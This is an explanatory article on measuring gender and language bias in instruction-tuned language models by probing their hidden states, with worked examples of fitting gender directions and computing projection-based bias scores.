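# Detecting and reducing gender and language bias in instruction-tuned language models through their hidden states

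## What a probe of hidden states measures, and what counts as bias

A language model predicts text by computing many intermediate numbers, called hidden states. These can contain an association, such as nurse with female, that doesn't appear in the model's answer. Researchers look for such associations with probes, which are small predictors that use the hidden states to estimate a property of the text, such as whether it concerns a woman or a man. A probe can also estimate which language the model's internal processing most resembles. Researchers can then use the pattern a probe finds to alter the model, so probes might help reduce bias as well as detect it.

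### From text to hidden states

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a token's list with information from the tokens before it. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer, and the space of all such lists is the activation space. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examined open models including Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, or about 131,000 numbers per token across all layers.

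A token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. The model also uses that state to choose the next token. After the final layer, it takes the dot product of the state with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary (it multiplies the numbers in the same position and adds up the results), converts the totals into probabilities, picks a token and repeats the process with that token added to the text.

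Developers first train a model to predict ordinary text. To make it an instruction-tuned model, they then train it on requests and suitable replies, and often on human ratings of its replies, until it follows instructions and answers as an assistant. This later training can teach a model to avoid stereotyped wording, but how much it also changes the hidden states is an open question for each model.

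### Reading a concept with a linear probe

To build a probe for a concept, a researcher collects texts that contain the concept and texts that lack it, runs them all through the model, and stores the hidden states from one layer. A linear probe then fits one weight to each number in the hidden state:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The researcher fits w and b on some of the texts and checks the predictions on others. The weights w form a vector in activation space, and p rises fastest when h moves along it, so this vector is one possible concept direction. The projection of a hidden state, its dot product with the direction scaled to length one, measures how far the state lies along that direction.

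Abdelwahab and colleagues trained such probes for four concepts, including ambition and envy, on between 8,296 and 15,350 example texts each. On Llama-3-8B, the probes performed well above chance at every layer and close to chance on the starting lists. The near-chance result is expected because the starting list for a final token doesn't depend on the text before it.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers because they take a reading without affecting the network. In one network, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the top. Alain and Bengio's explanation is that deeper layers rearrange the information into a form that a simple rule can read, since no layer can add information about the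 picture that the input lacked. They give the example of a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw computer code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone who needs to run from the lion. A probe therefore measures how readily a linear rule can extract a concept from a layer, and a poor score does not show that the concept is absent.

### Why a concept might lie along a direction

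The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that many concepts correspond to straight lines through a model's representation space. There is no obvious reason why a concept as loose as "female rather than male" should correspond to a line in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized the hypothesis in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, with male to female and English to French among their examples.

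Part of their argument follows from the way a model picks its next word. Suppose the text so far is "Long live the", and the candidates are "king" and "queen". Write h for the last hidden state and u(word) for the vector that the model stores for each word at its output. The model makes a word's probability proportional to exp(h · u(word)), and so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king)).

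Now suppose that u(woman) − u(man), and the difference for every other such pair, points in the same direction as u(queen) − u(king). Then in every pair, the log-odds of the female word increase linearly with the projection of h onto that direction, and only the slope differs between pairs. A linear probe computes this projection.

Earlier researchers had called a concept "linear" in three senses: word pairs that differ in the concept share a direction, a linear probe can read the concept, or adding a vector to the hidden state (steering) changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts. Park and colleagues proved that the three senses agree if one measures angles so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles.

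They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 27 concepts, four of them pairs of languages. For 26 concepts, the word pairs lined up with a shared direction far better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation of a thing to its parts. A French–Spanish direction built from single words separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the male–female direction did not, as expected. As they added more of the male–female direction after "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

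A fitted probe is more likely than a direction from word pairs to capture other concepts along with the intended one. Park and colleagues point out that if the French texts in a training set were mostly about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness. They also prove that training does not determine the geometry of the hidden states, because stretching or skewing them and making a compensating change to the output vectors leaves the probabilities exactly the same. The size of an ordinary dot product therefore has no guaranteed meaning, and a tester has to show by experiment that it tracks the concept.

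*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that, in a simplified mathematical model of text, linear representations arise as a by-product of learning which words follow which contexts. That would explain why quite different networks show the same structure. However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the proofs cover only the last layer, whereas experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

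The survey also gives counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. In a model trained on records of Othello games, probes for black against white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%, so whether the concept appeared linear depended on how the researchers described it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity can be tested only if it specifies the model, layer, concept and data. Gender is one of their examples, since some studies define it by word pairs like king and queen and others by sentences about a nurse. Finding a direction under one definition does not establish a direction under the other.

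The idea of a gender direction goes back to word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, combined ten differences, such as she minus he, into a single direction in an embedding built from Google News. They also projected occupations onto the she–he line. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist fell at one end, and maestro, skipper and philosopher towards the other. The order agreed moderately with crowd workers' ratings of stereotypes (a rank correlation of 0.51). Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science* in 2017, adapted a psychological test of implicit associations to word vectors and found a range of known human biases. Kim, Wattenberg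 and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, presented at a conference in 2018, extended the approach to the inner layers of image networks. They trained a linear classifier to separate user-supplied examples of a concept, such as stripes, from random images, and called the direction perpendicular to its boundary the "concept activation vector". They then measured how much a small push along that vector changed the network's score for "zebra". Most later methods for language models recognisably derive from this work.

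### When an association counts as gender bias

A model needs a gender direction, or something equivalent, to choose the right pronouns, so having one is not in itself a bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished words that have a gender by definition, such as "queen" or "brother", from words that do not, such as "receptionist". They treated a lean towards one gender as a fault only in the second group.

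For models that read whole sentences, whether a gendered representation counts as bias depends on the context. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) defines implicit gender bias as a tendency to associate entities, such as nurse or electrician, with one gender when the prompt gives no cue. "She is a nurse" contains a marker, a word that states the gender outright, so a model that represents the nurse as female is using information in the sentence. "My friend is a nurse" has no marker, so any lean towards female comes from the word "nurse" and what the model learned in training. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) uses a broader definition, which counts any difference in predictions caused by how the model represents femininity and masculinity. The paper adds that such a difference may or may not do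 harm, depending on the context.

One can measure the lean in two places. Internal bias is an association in the hidden states, and expressed bias is an association or unequal treatment in the model's outputs; the literature calls them intrinsic and extrinsic bias. Bouchouchi and colleagues measure the expressed kind by having the model continue a neutral prompt many times and counting the results:

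expressed bias = (female − male) / (female + male + neutral)

Bias can be measured in a model's output or in its hidden states. If 60 of 100 continuations of a prompt about a nurse are female, 10 male and 30 neutral, the output bias score is (60 − 10)/100 = 0.5. To measure internal bias, researchers take the last token's hidden state for the same prompt and project it onto a gender direction. Studies disagree on how closely the two measures correlate.

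People use "the model is biased" to mean three different things, which need separate tests. First, a model may reproduce a factual regularity, such as by answering correctly when asked whether most nurses are women. Bouchouchi and colleagues do not regard such factual knowledge as a problem in itself, and Caliskan and colleagues had already noted that some of the associations they recovered were accurate. Second, a model may contain an association, so that its hidden state for a nurse of unspecified gender lies towards the female side. Third, the association may affect the model's output, such as when it writes "she" in a story or rates a man's application for a nursing post lower.

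Lee and colleagues distinguish how a representation forms from how the model uses it. An accurate probe shows that a linear rule can recover the concept from the hidden states at some layer, but not that later layers use it to produce the answer. To show that the model uses the concept, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

### Three senses of language bias

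"Language bias" covers three different things. The first concerns internal processing. When a model answers a French question in French, its middle-layer hidden states may look more like those for English text, and a probe can assign a latent language to them. The second is a preference between languages in the model's answers or sources. The model may answer English questions more fully, or give more weight to an English document than to a Swahili one that contains the same facts. The third is dialect prejudice, in which the model's assessment of people depends on their dialect. If two users make the same request, one in standard English and the other in a regional or ethnic dialect, the model may estimate their competence or character differently.

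The existence of a language direction doesn't establish any of these kinds of bias. A model has to represent the language of a text in order to continue it, so the French–Spanish result of Park and colleagues shows that the language is readable but isn't evidence of favouritism. A model might also show one kind of bias without another. It might work through English-like states and still serve French speakers well, or rank French documents last without relying on such states. A probe that identifies languages would most likely label both dialect speakers' requests "English" and miss the prejudice, which lies in the link from the way of speaking to a judgement of the speaker.

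### Why testers look past the answers

The simplest reason to probe hidden states is that instruction-tuned models often produce few gendered words to count. When Cyberey and colleagues asked chat and instruction-tuned models which gender a sentence indicated, some did not reply with a gender word until the researchers supplied the opening of the answer. The expressed score above has a similar limitation, since it is zero both for a model that always writes "they" and for one that writes "she" and "he" equally often. Bouchouchi and colleagues accept this deliberately because they define bias as a marked preference for one gender, but a model that scores zero can still have a strong gender association in its hidden states.

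Output scores also change with the wording of the test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six open instruction-tuned models prompts about people with physical attributes such as a moustache or long hair, and recorded the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an explicit instruction, the two features that make a prompt look like a bias test. They measured change as half the sum of the absolute differences in the three pronouns' shares, so a shift from 70% "he", 20% "she" and 10% "they" to 30%, 20% and 50% would score 0.4.

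Most of the models averaged about 0.5. Mentioning gender had more effect than adding an instruction, except in Llama-3.1-8B, which hardly responded to the mention of gender. In every model, test-like wording increased the use of "they" and reduced the use of "he", while its effect on "she" varied. Only 1.5% of the continuations with "they" went on to state a gender, so the neutral pronouns mostly did not just delay a gendered reference. When Gao and Kreiss reworded two published benchmarks to make gender more prominent, the bias scores changed significantly and sometimes reversed.

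Some of this is unsurprising, because asking a model for a "gendered pronoun" is a different task from asking it for a word. Gao and Kreiss think differences between training text about gender bias and other training text are enough to explain the results, so they don't conclude that the models recognise a test. Their evidence is limited to English pronouns and physical attributes. Even so, it makes it hard to treat a single benchmark score as a property of the model alone.

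By reading hidden states, a tester can take a measurement from "My friend is a nurse" without asking about gender or waiting for the model to produce a pronoun. The result still depends on wording, because the model computes its hidden states from the prompt, and a different sentence about the same nurse gives different numbers. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which is why nearly all the published tests use open models.

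## Writing the contrast sentences and fitting the direction

To fit a gender direction, researchers need sentences whose gender is already known. They usually use contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the concept of interest, such as "The woman works as a nurse" and "The man works as a nurse". The gender markers, here "woman" and "man", supply the labels for fitting. Researchers then apply the fitted direction to the sentences they ultimately want to measure, which have no markers, such as "My friend is a nurse".

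### Contrast pairs and neutral versions

Pairing removes what the two sentences share. Suppose a hidden state is roughly the sum of a part c that comes from the sentence frame and a part g that comes from the marker. Then

h(woman) − h(man) ≈ (c + g(woman)) − (c + g(man)) = g(woman) − g(man)

and the frame drops out. The sum is only an approximation, because the layers mix frame and marker, so researchers average the difference over many frames. If the female sentences were mostly about nurses and the male ones mostly about engineers, c would not cancel. The direction would then contain occupation as well as gender, and nurses would get a female score that came from the researcher's own sentences.

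Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, built 340 contexts by combining 44 professions with five sentence frames each, and 20 traits and 20 activities with three frames each. For gender, they filled the contexts with eight marker pairs, such as man and woman, to get 340 contrast pairs, and they did the same for race, religion and age. Several marker pairs are better than one because any two words differ in more than gender. For example, "man" can also mean people in general, unlike "woman". Averaging over eight pairs mostly keeps what they have in common.

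They also put "person" or "individual" into the same contexts to make 680 neutral sentences per attribute. If the neutral sentences had come from somewhere else, a probe could have separated them from the other sentences by topic. In 22 of 24 combinations of model and attribute, the neutral sentences lay close to the midpoint between the two groups, relative to the distance between the groups.

Template sentences are stiff and resemble one another, so a direction that works on them may not work on ordinary prose. Hai and Li therefore had an instruction-tuned model paraphrase some of them and checked that the paraphrases kept the marker. Abdelwahab and colleagues instead started from 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from English books. They had GPT-4o write two new texts modelled on a passage, one with the concept and one without. They then relabelled every text with a separate prompt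 and kept only the pairs with opposite labels. One pair for ambition was "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this". Even these two texts differ in whether they contain a number, and Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that such cues may remain in their data.

Cyberey and colleagues used sentences that ChatGPT had written around gender-coded adjectives, and replaced the explicit gender terms with neutral ones in half of them. A researcher can use the neutralised sentences to test whether a direction responds to stereotyped description alone. But if the researcher also includes them in the fitting set with the label "female", the direction will contain the stereotype, and a later finding that stereotyped sentences score as female will be partly circular.

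### Grammatical gender

Every noun in Spanish and French is masculine or feminine, and articles and adjectives agree with it. "Mesa", the Spanish word for table, is feminine even though a table has no gender. "El enfermero" and "la enfermera" (a male and a female nurse) differ in grammatical gender as well as in the person's gender, so a direction fitted on such pairs may place "mesa" on the female side. The neutral version has a similar problem, because the word for person is grammatically feminine in both languages ("la persona", "la personne"), whatever the person's gender.

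One solution is to fit grammatical gender separately, on nouns for things, and then remove it. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, collected almost 6,000 such nouns in each language, balanced between masculine and feminine, and placed each one in ten bland templates that describe the noun as mentioned or observed in a text. They fitted a direction d of length one to the difference between the two groups, and subtracted the part of each hidden state that lies along it:

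h′ = h − (h · d) d

Any gender information left in h′ should mostly concern people. They checked this with 100 pairs of occupations per language, such as "actor" and "actriz". With their best fitting method, the removal closed 93% of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns on average, but left 82% of the gap between male and female occupation words. It's hard to say whether the loss of the other 18% is damage, because "actor" and "actriz" also differ in grammatical gender, and that part of the gap should be removed.

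Xiao and Li also repeated the fit with natural sentences from Wikipedia. Fitting with templates removed slightly more of the noun gap in all six combinations of language and model, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. Xiao and Li conclude that templates are the better source, but their combined score, which also counts how well the occupation gap survives, supports this less clearly, because Wikipedia sentences did better in three of the six combinations. All the models were BERT-type models, which read a sentence in both directions at once, and the study used only the final layer, so the percentages may not hold for instruction-tuned models that generate text.

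### Script and tokenisation

For a language direction, the contrast pairs are parallel translations. Many researchers take them from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in about 200 languages. Both sentences in a pair have the same content, so it cancels, as the frame does for gender. But a Hindi sentence and its English translation differ in script as well as language, and script accounts for much of the difference between their hidden states.

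*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee et al., 2026) looked for neurons that respond mainly to one language, first in its usual script and then with the same sentences converted into Latin letters. If the neurons represented the language itself, the two sets should have been mostly the same. Their overlap, meaning the neurons in both sets divided by the neurons in either, was typically below 0.3, and the overlap with the neurons for English was close to zero. Scrambling the word order made much less difference, with overlaps often above 0.7 for languages that have a distinctive script. So a "Hindi neuron" seems to respond largely to Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi.

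Like individual neurons, fitted directions can mix script with language. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) took Hindi and Arabic sentences written in both their native script and Latin letters, and subtracted one script's average hidden state from the other's. The language is the same within each pair, so the result is a direction for script. In the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe separated the two scripts almost perfectly. The researchers then averaged the Hindi and Arabic directions and added the result to the model's hidden states while it answered in other languages. Most answers in scripts such as Greek, Cyrillic and Thai switched to Latin letters. When the researchers subtracted the direction instead, Polish answers sometimes drifted towards Cyrillic and French ones towards Arabic script. The direction therefore represents a broad contrast between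 Latin and other scripts, and a direction fitted to English and Hindi translations will probably include some of that contrast.

Script can't explain the difference between languages that share an alphabet. For Spanish, French and German, *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found very little alignment between a linear probe's directions and the model's output embeddings for those languages' tokens. So an English–French direction is safer to interpret than an English–Hindi one. A study that needs Hindi can include it in both Devanagari and Latin script, so that script no longer predicts the language label. Serbian allows the same control with ordinary text because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin.

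Tokenisation can cause a similar confusion. Gurgurov and colleagues note that Llama-3 splits Devanagari text into pieces smaller than a character. The last token of a Hindi text may therefore be part of a character, while the last token of the English text is a whole word. A probe that reads the last token could separate the two texts for that reason alone.

### Which token, which layer and which format

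The researcher also has to choose which hidden states to use, commonly either the last token's state or the average over all tokens. The two can give different results. In "The nurse said that she was tired", the state at "nurse" is not affected by the later "she", while an average over the sentence includes the state at "she".

When Abdelwahab and colleagues compared the two on short texts, the average did better at most layers. However, an average of the starting lists, which contain no context, already identified ambition with 87% accuracy, so much of the average's success may come from which words occur in the text. In 32-sentence stories where only two linking sentences expressed ambition, the output of the last-token probe rose and fell with the concept, but the running average failed to track it. Averaging would dilute the signal in the same way in a bias test on long prompts, such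 as job applications.

Very early layers are a poor choice for a last-token probe of gender. Cyberey and colleagues found that gender directions improved towards the later layers in all eight models they tested. In the last few layers, however, a projection can determine the odds of "she" against "he", as it can with "king" and "queen". A direction taken there may capture little more than which pronoun comes next, which the tester could have read from the output probabilities.

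Instruction-tuned models are trained on conversations in which special tokens separate the user's text from the reply. If the researcher keeps this format, the last token before the answer is no longer the last word of the test sentence. In a typical prompt, Cyberey and colleagues asked which gender the following sentence mentioned, gave the sentence, and began the reply with "The gender mentioned is". They read the hidden state at the final "is". They used 20 wordings of the question for fitting and 14 others for validation, so the direction doesn't depend on one phrase.

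It may still depend on the question. When the same researchers applied a direction from the small model Qwen-1.8B to a different task, in which the model filled a gap with a pronoun, the projections still correlated with the output (0.82). However, most of them had moved to the female side, including those for prompts where the model favoured male pronouns, so the direction's zero point did not carry over to the new task. It is safest to fit and test the direction in the same format and at the same token position.

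The studies described so far made quite different choices, and their directions aren't interchangeable:

| Study | Texts | Token | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hai and Li | Templates with man, woman or person | Average over all tokens | Middle |
| Xiao and Li | Nouns in templates or Wikipedia sentences | The noun's own tokens | Last |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | The same sentence in two scripts | Average over all tokens | Each layer |
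| Abdelwahab and colleagues | Rewritten book passages | Last token or average | Each layer |
| Cyberey and colleagues | A question about gender and a sentence | Last token of the answer's opening | The one with the lowest error |

### Logistic regression and difference in means

Logistic regression is the linear probe from the previous section. To find its weights w and constant b, the researcher gives each female text the label y = 1 and each male text y = −1, and minimises

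Σ log(1 + exp(−y (w · h + b))) + λ‖w‖²

Each term in the sum is close to zero when its text lies well on the correct side, and grows as the text moves toward the wrong side. The last term keeps the weights small. This is necessary because a few hundred texts are too few to determine 4,096 weights, and many different directions would separate the training texts perfectly.

The difference in means has nothing to tune:

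u = average of h over female texts − average of h over male texts

The two methods generally give different directions, and Hai and Li's mathematics shows why. They model the female and male texts as two clouds of points with the same shape, described by a covariance matrix Σ, whose centres differ by Δ. The quality measure is the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random female text above a random male one. For a probe with weights w it is

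AUC = Φ( w · Δ / √(2 wᵀΣw) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best possible choice is w = Σ⁻¹Δ, which gives less weight to dimensions in which hidden states vary a lot for other reasons. Logistic regression approaches this direction when it has enough data. The difference in means is Δ itself.

For example, suppose gender shifts the centre by 2 units along each of two axes, and the variance within each gender is 1 along the first axis and 9 along the second. The difference in means weights the axes equally and reaches an AUC of 0.81. The best direction gives the first axis nine times the weight of the second and reaches 0.93. But only the difference in means, Δ, leads from the average male text to the average female text. So logistic regression is better for detecting a concept, while the difference in means is the more natural choice for describing what changes or for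 altering the hidden states.

With few texts, Σ is also hard to estimate, since for 4,096 dimensions it has over eight million distinct entries. A plain average is more stable. Xiao and Li compared the difference in means with two classifiers for removing grammatical gender. The difference in means closed 93% of the noun gap, against 77% for a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin, and 44% for linear discriminant analysis, which estimates Σ⁻¹Δ. They take this as a sign that grammatical gender is a general shift between two populations of nouns. But the test favours the difference in means, because removing the difference between two averages makes them coincide almost by construction, even on new nouns from the same population. The result therefore supports using the difference in means for removal, but it is weak evidence about which method detects gender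 best.

### Concept activation vectors

Both methods above need an opposite, male for female or French for English. The concept activation vector of Kim and colleagues uses random text instead, and scales the weights of the fitted logistic regression to length one:

v = w / ‖w‖

The method suits concepts without a natural opposite, and it can treat several groups separately.

Contrasting with random text suits gender less well. Some random text isn't about people, so a "female against random" vector will partly represent whether a text mentions a person. A sentence about a man may then score fairly high on it. Contrast pairs avoid this because both sentences in a pair mention a person.

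In the 2025 conference paper *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer tested a variant that separates each group from all the other texts in a labelled dataset. On short biographies labelled for gender based on pronouns, it predicted gender with an average F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. When the vectors were fitted on other datasets, the score fell to 0.45 on the biographies, and from 0.38 to 0.23 on comments labelled for the groups they mention.

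Part of this drop may come from the threshold. F1 depends on the cut-off between yes and no, and if a new dataset shifts all the projections, as in the pronoun task of Cyberey and colleagues, a good direction can still give a low F1. Part of the drop must also come from the labels, because "the subject of this biography is a woman" and "this comment mentions women" are different concepts, and a vector for one won't necessarily detect the other.

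### Weighted mean difference

Cyberey and colleagues wanted a direction that reflects how strongly a model associates a text with a gender, without relying on people to label the texts. Their weighted mean difference uses the model's own output probabilities. For each prompt x they add up the probabilities of female words as the next token ("she", "woman", "female" and so on), do the same for male words, and subtract:

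s(x) = P(female words) − P(male words)

A prompt with s above 0.05 goes into the female group, one below −0.05 into the male group, and the rest are neutral. The researchers sampled 800 prompts for each gender. With h₀ as the average hidden state of the neutral prompts, the vector for the female group is

v(F) = Σ s(x) (h(x) − h₀) / Σ s(x)

A prompt with s = 0.9 therefore counts nine times as much as one with s = 0.1. The male vector v(M) has the same formula, and its weights also come out positive because the minus signs cancel. The final direction is

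v = v(F)/‖v(F)‖ − v(M)/‖v(M)‖

The neutral prompts affect the result only because of the scaling to length one. Otherwise, h₀ would cancel in the subtraction, leaving an ordinary difference of weighted averages. The scaling also makes each gender contribute equally, even if, say, the male prompts lie much closer to neutral than the female ones.

This gives one candidate direction per layer. To choose between them, Cyberey and colleagues project a separate set of n prompts onto each candidate and look for prompts whose projection has the wrong sign, such as a negative projection when the model favours female words. The error of a layer is

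error = √( (1/n) × sum of s(x)² over the prompts with the wrong sign )

so that mistakes on strongly gendered prompts cost more. Among 100 prompts, a single mistake at s = 0.9 gives an error of 0.09, and a single mistake at s = 0.1 gives 0.01. They pick the layer with the lowest error after excluding the last 5% of layers. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 25 of 32. The rule is cheap, since earlier work often had to try an intervention at every layer and compare the results.

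The error depends only on signs, so they also measured how closely the size of the projection follows s(x) on 1,600 validation prompts. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.98 for the eight chat and instruction-tuned models. This was higher than with the difference in means in six models and equal in two. The gain was large in three models, from 0.69 to 0.88 for Qwen-7B, from 0.84 to 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.89 to 0.98 for Mistral-Nemo-12B. In the others it was at most 0.04. In Qwen-7B, the difference in means gave some male-leaning prompts a female projection.

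These correlations are weaker evidence of bias than they look. The method uses s(x) to weight the prompts and is then judged by its agreement with s(x), which gives it an advantage over a method that ignores the weights. Many of the sentences also state the gender outright, so a model that answers the question correctly will produce a high correlation on them. The researcher still supplies the lists of gendered words and the question, so the method works "without labels" only in a limited sense.

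The weighted mean difference has a more basic problem when the goal is to find associations that the answers don't reveal, because it sorts prompts by the model's output. If a prompt has a female lean in the hidden states but even output probabilities, the method counts it as neutral and uses it to help set the zero point for measuring other prompts. Contrast pairs with known markers don't have this problem, so a direction fitted to them is a more independent way to detect hidden associations. The weighted mean difference is still a good choice for altering outputs, since it finds a direction closely linked to the model's word choice.

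### Nonlinear and multi-layer detectors

All the methods so far score a text with a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state. A small neural network can also use combinations of those numbers, for instance when one feature indicates "female" only if another is present. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) trained two-layer networks on hidden states from the reasoning that models write before an answer, to predict whether the model would choose a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical one or "unknown". Most of the networks did so reliably, and the weak ones all used hidden states from the language model's earliest layers. However, a network of this kind doesn't provide a direction for scoring new sentences or altering the model.

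A recursive feature machine is a nonlinear method that does provide one. It starts with a flexible predictor f that judges a text by its similarity to the training texts. For each training text, it computes the gradient ∇f, which points in the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would change the prediction most. It then combines the gradients into a matrix:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ

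The method uses M to stretch the activation space along the directions that affect the prediction, fits f again, and repeats this a few times. The leading eigenvector of the final M, which is the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive on average, serves as the concept direction. A researcher can find a concept direction at every layer, project a text's activations onto these directions, and train a final predictor on all the projections.

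This kind of multi-layer detector can find a concept that is spread over several layers and weak in each. It also accepts graded labels, such as crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped a job is, whereas the difference-in-means method needs two groups. Its score is harder to interpret because it doesn't correspond to a single projection. The detector is also more flexible, so it can more easily learn accidental patterns in the training texts and needs stricter checks.

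### Whether one direction is enough for gender

If a nonlinear probe predicted gender much better than a linear one, a single direction would miss some of the information about gender in the hidden states. In the 2026 conference paper *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer compared the two kinds of probe across 11 model families and eight datasets with labels for gender, ethnicity, religion and other attributes. They averaged each text's final hidden states, then trained a linear layer and a network with one hidden layer on the averages. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores roughly the share of positive examples in the data.

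Overall the linear layer did slightly better than the nonlinear network, by a statistically significant 0.08 standard deviations. The nonlinear network was clearly better on a dataset of tweets labeled for African American English and on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments. It was also better for a few models, including Llama-3.2-1B, but not consistently for other Llama models.

To find out whether the network had learned something general, Schröder and colleagues trained both probes on one dataset and tested them on others. The network still outperformed the linear probe when both were trained on Jigsaw, but it did consistently worse when they were trained on a collection of hate speech. Jigsaw is 10 to 20 times larger than the hate-speech datasets, so the network may need that much data. Most bias datasets are small, and for those the researchers recommend a linear probe as the first choice.

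On the biographies, the linear layer scored 1.00 for binary gender in ten of the 11 families and 0.97 in the other, which left little room for improvement. The researchers point out that this case is easy because the labels come from pronouns. On the two hate-speech datasets, which cover many groups and have less consistent labels, the linear layer scored between 0.08 and 0.31. The network did little better, so the low scores seem to come more from the labels or the hidden states than from the linearity of the probe.

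The study shows that one direction is enough to tell texts about women from texts about men when the texts contain markers. It doesn't show that the same direction measures gender lean in "My friend is a nurse", which has no marker, or that the direction contains all the gender information in a hidden state, since a probe can classify a text from one good clue without using the others.

A single line between female and male also leaves no place for anyone who is neither, a limitation that Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. Schröder, Schulz and Hammer use a formula that extends to more groups. With ē(i) as the average hidden state of group i and μ as the average of all the group averages, each group has its own direction:

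a(i) = ē(i) − μ

For two groups, a(1) and a(2) are opposites and each is half the difference in means, so the familiar gender direction is a special case. For women, men and nonbinary people, the three directions generally span a plane. Projecting everything onto the female–male line discards the plane's second dimension, so a text about a nonbinary person may get the same near-zero score as a text that doesn't mention gender.

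## Turning the direction into a gender bias score

A fitted direction detects gender. It measures bias only when researchers apply it to sentences without a gender marker, such as "My friend is a nurse" and "My friend is a butcher", and compare where the sentences fall along the direction. Researchers have scored this comparison in several ways, and the scores don't all measure the same kind of bias.

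### The projection score

The most direct method comes from Bouchouchi and colleagues, who compare the members of a category, such as professions, with one another. They combine 14 professions with six neutral subjects, among them "My friend", "This person" and "Someone I know", which gives 84 sentences. At each layer they fit a gender direction v of length one, using a regularised difference in means over pairs such as woman and man. They then project the last token's hidden state for every sentence onto v and average the six results for each profession e:

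s(e) = average of h(p, e) · v over the six subjects p

Every profession appears with the same six subjects, so a subject that leans slightly male moves all the professions by about the same amount. The score for the whole category is the spread of these averages, divided by the mean length of the hidden states:

S = standard deviation of s(e) / mean of ‖h(p, e)‖

In an invented example, four professions have these projections: nurse +2.0, teacher +0.5, editor 0 and electrician −2.5. Their mean is 0. Their squares are 4, 0.25, 0 and 6.25, which average 2.625, and the square root of that is about 1.62. If the hidden states have a mean length of 20, the score is 1.62/20, or about 0.08.

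S divides by length because hidden states tend to be longer in later layers. If one layer doubled every number, the projections and the lengths would both double and S would stay the same. But the length also includes everything the sentences have in common. If that shared part grew while the professions' projections onto v stayed the same, S would fall even though the gender association had not changed. Scores from different layers or models are therefore only roughly comparable. Differences between professions would be easier to interpret as a fraction of the distance between sentences with explicit gender markers. If "My friend is a woman" and "My friend is a man" were 9 units apart along v, the nurse and electrician sentences, which are 4.5 units apart, would differ by half as much as the two explicit statements of gender.

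A lean that all professions share has no effect on S. If all four examples moved 3 units towards male, even the nurse would end up at −1, but the score would still be 0.08. This suits Bouchouchi and colleagues, who want to know whether a model associates some professions with women and others with men. Testing whether a model treats everyone as male by default requires the average projection instead, and a neutral value to compare it with. Cyberey and colleagues point out that the origin of the activation space may not be the neutral point, so a projection of zero doesn't necessarily mean "no gender". One remedy is to subtract the projection of a sentence such as "My friend is a person". If that sentence had a projection of −1, the editor at 0 would lean female by one unit.

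S would also be the same if the projections for the nurse and the electrician were swapped. A tester should therefore report the individual projections as well, since only they show whether the pattern follows the stereotype.

### Comparing the score with random directions

Whether 0.08 is large depends on how much the professions' hidden states differ in general. *Nurse* and *electrician* have different meanings, so their hidden states will differ a little along almost any direction. Bouchouchi and colleagues draw 200 random vectors of length one, compute S for each, and use the 2.5th to 97.5th percentile range of these scores as their baseline. They treat a score above this range as evidence of gender polarisation.

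A short calculation gives the size of the baseline. For random directions in d dimensions, the average variance of the projections is

(mean squared distance of the entities from their common average) / d

Suppose the four professions lie about 10 units from their average in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Their spread along a random direction is then typically about 0.16 (10/√4096), which gives a score of 0.008. The gender score in the example is ten times as large.

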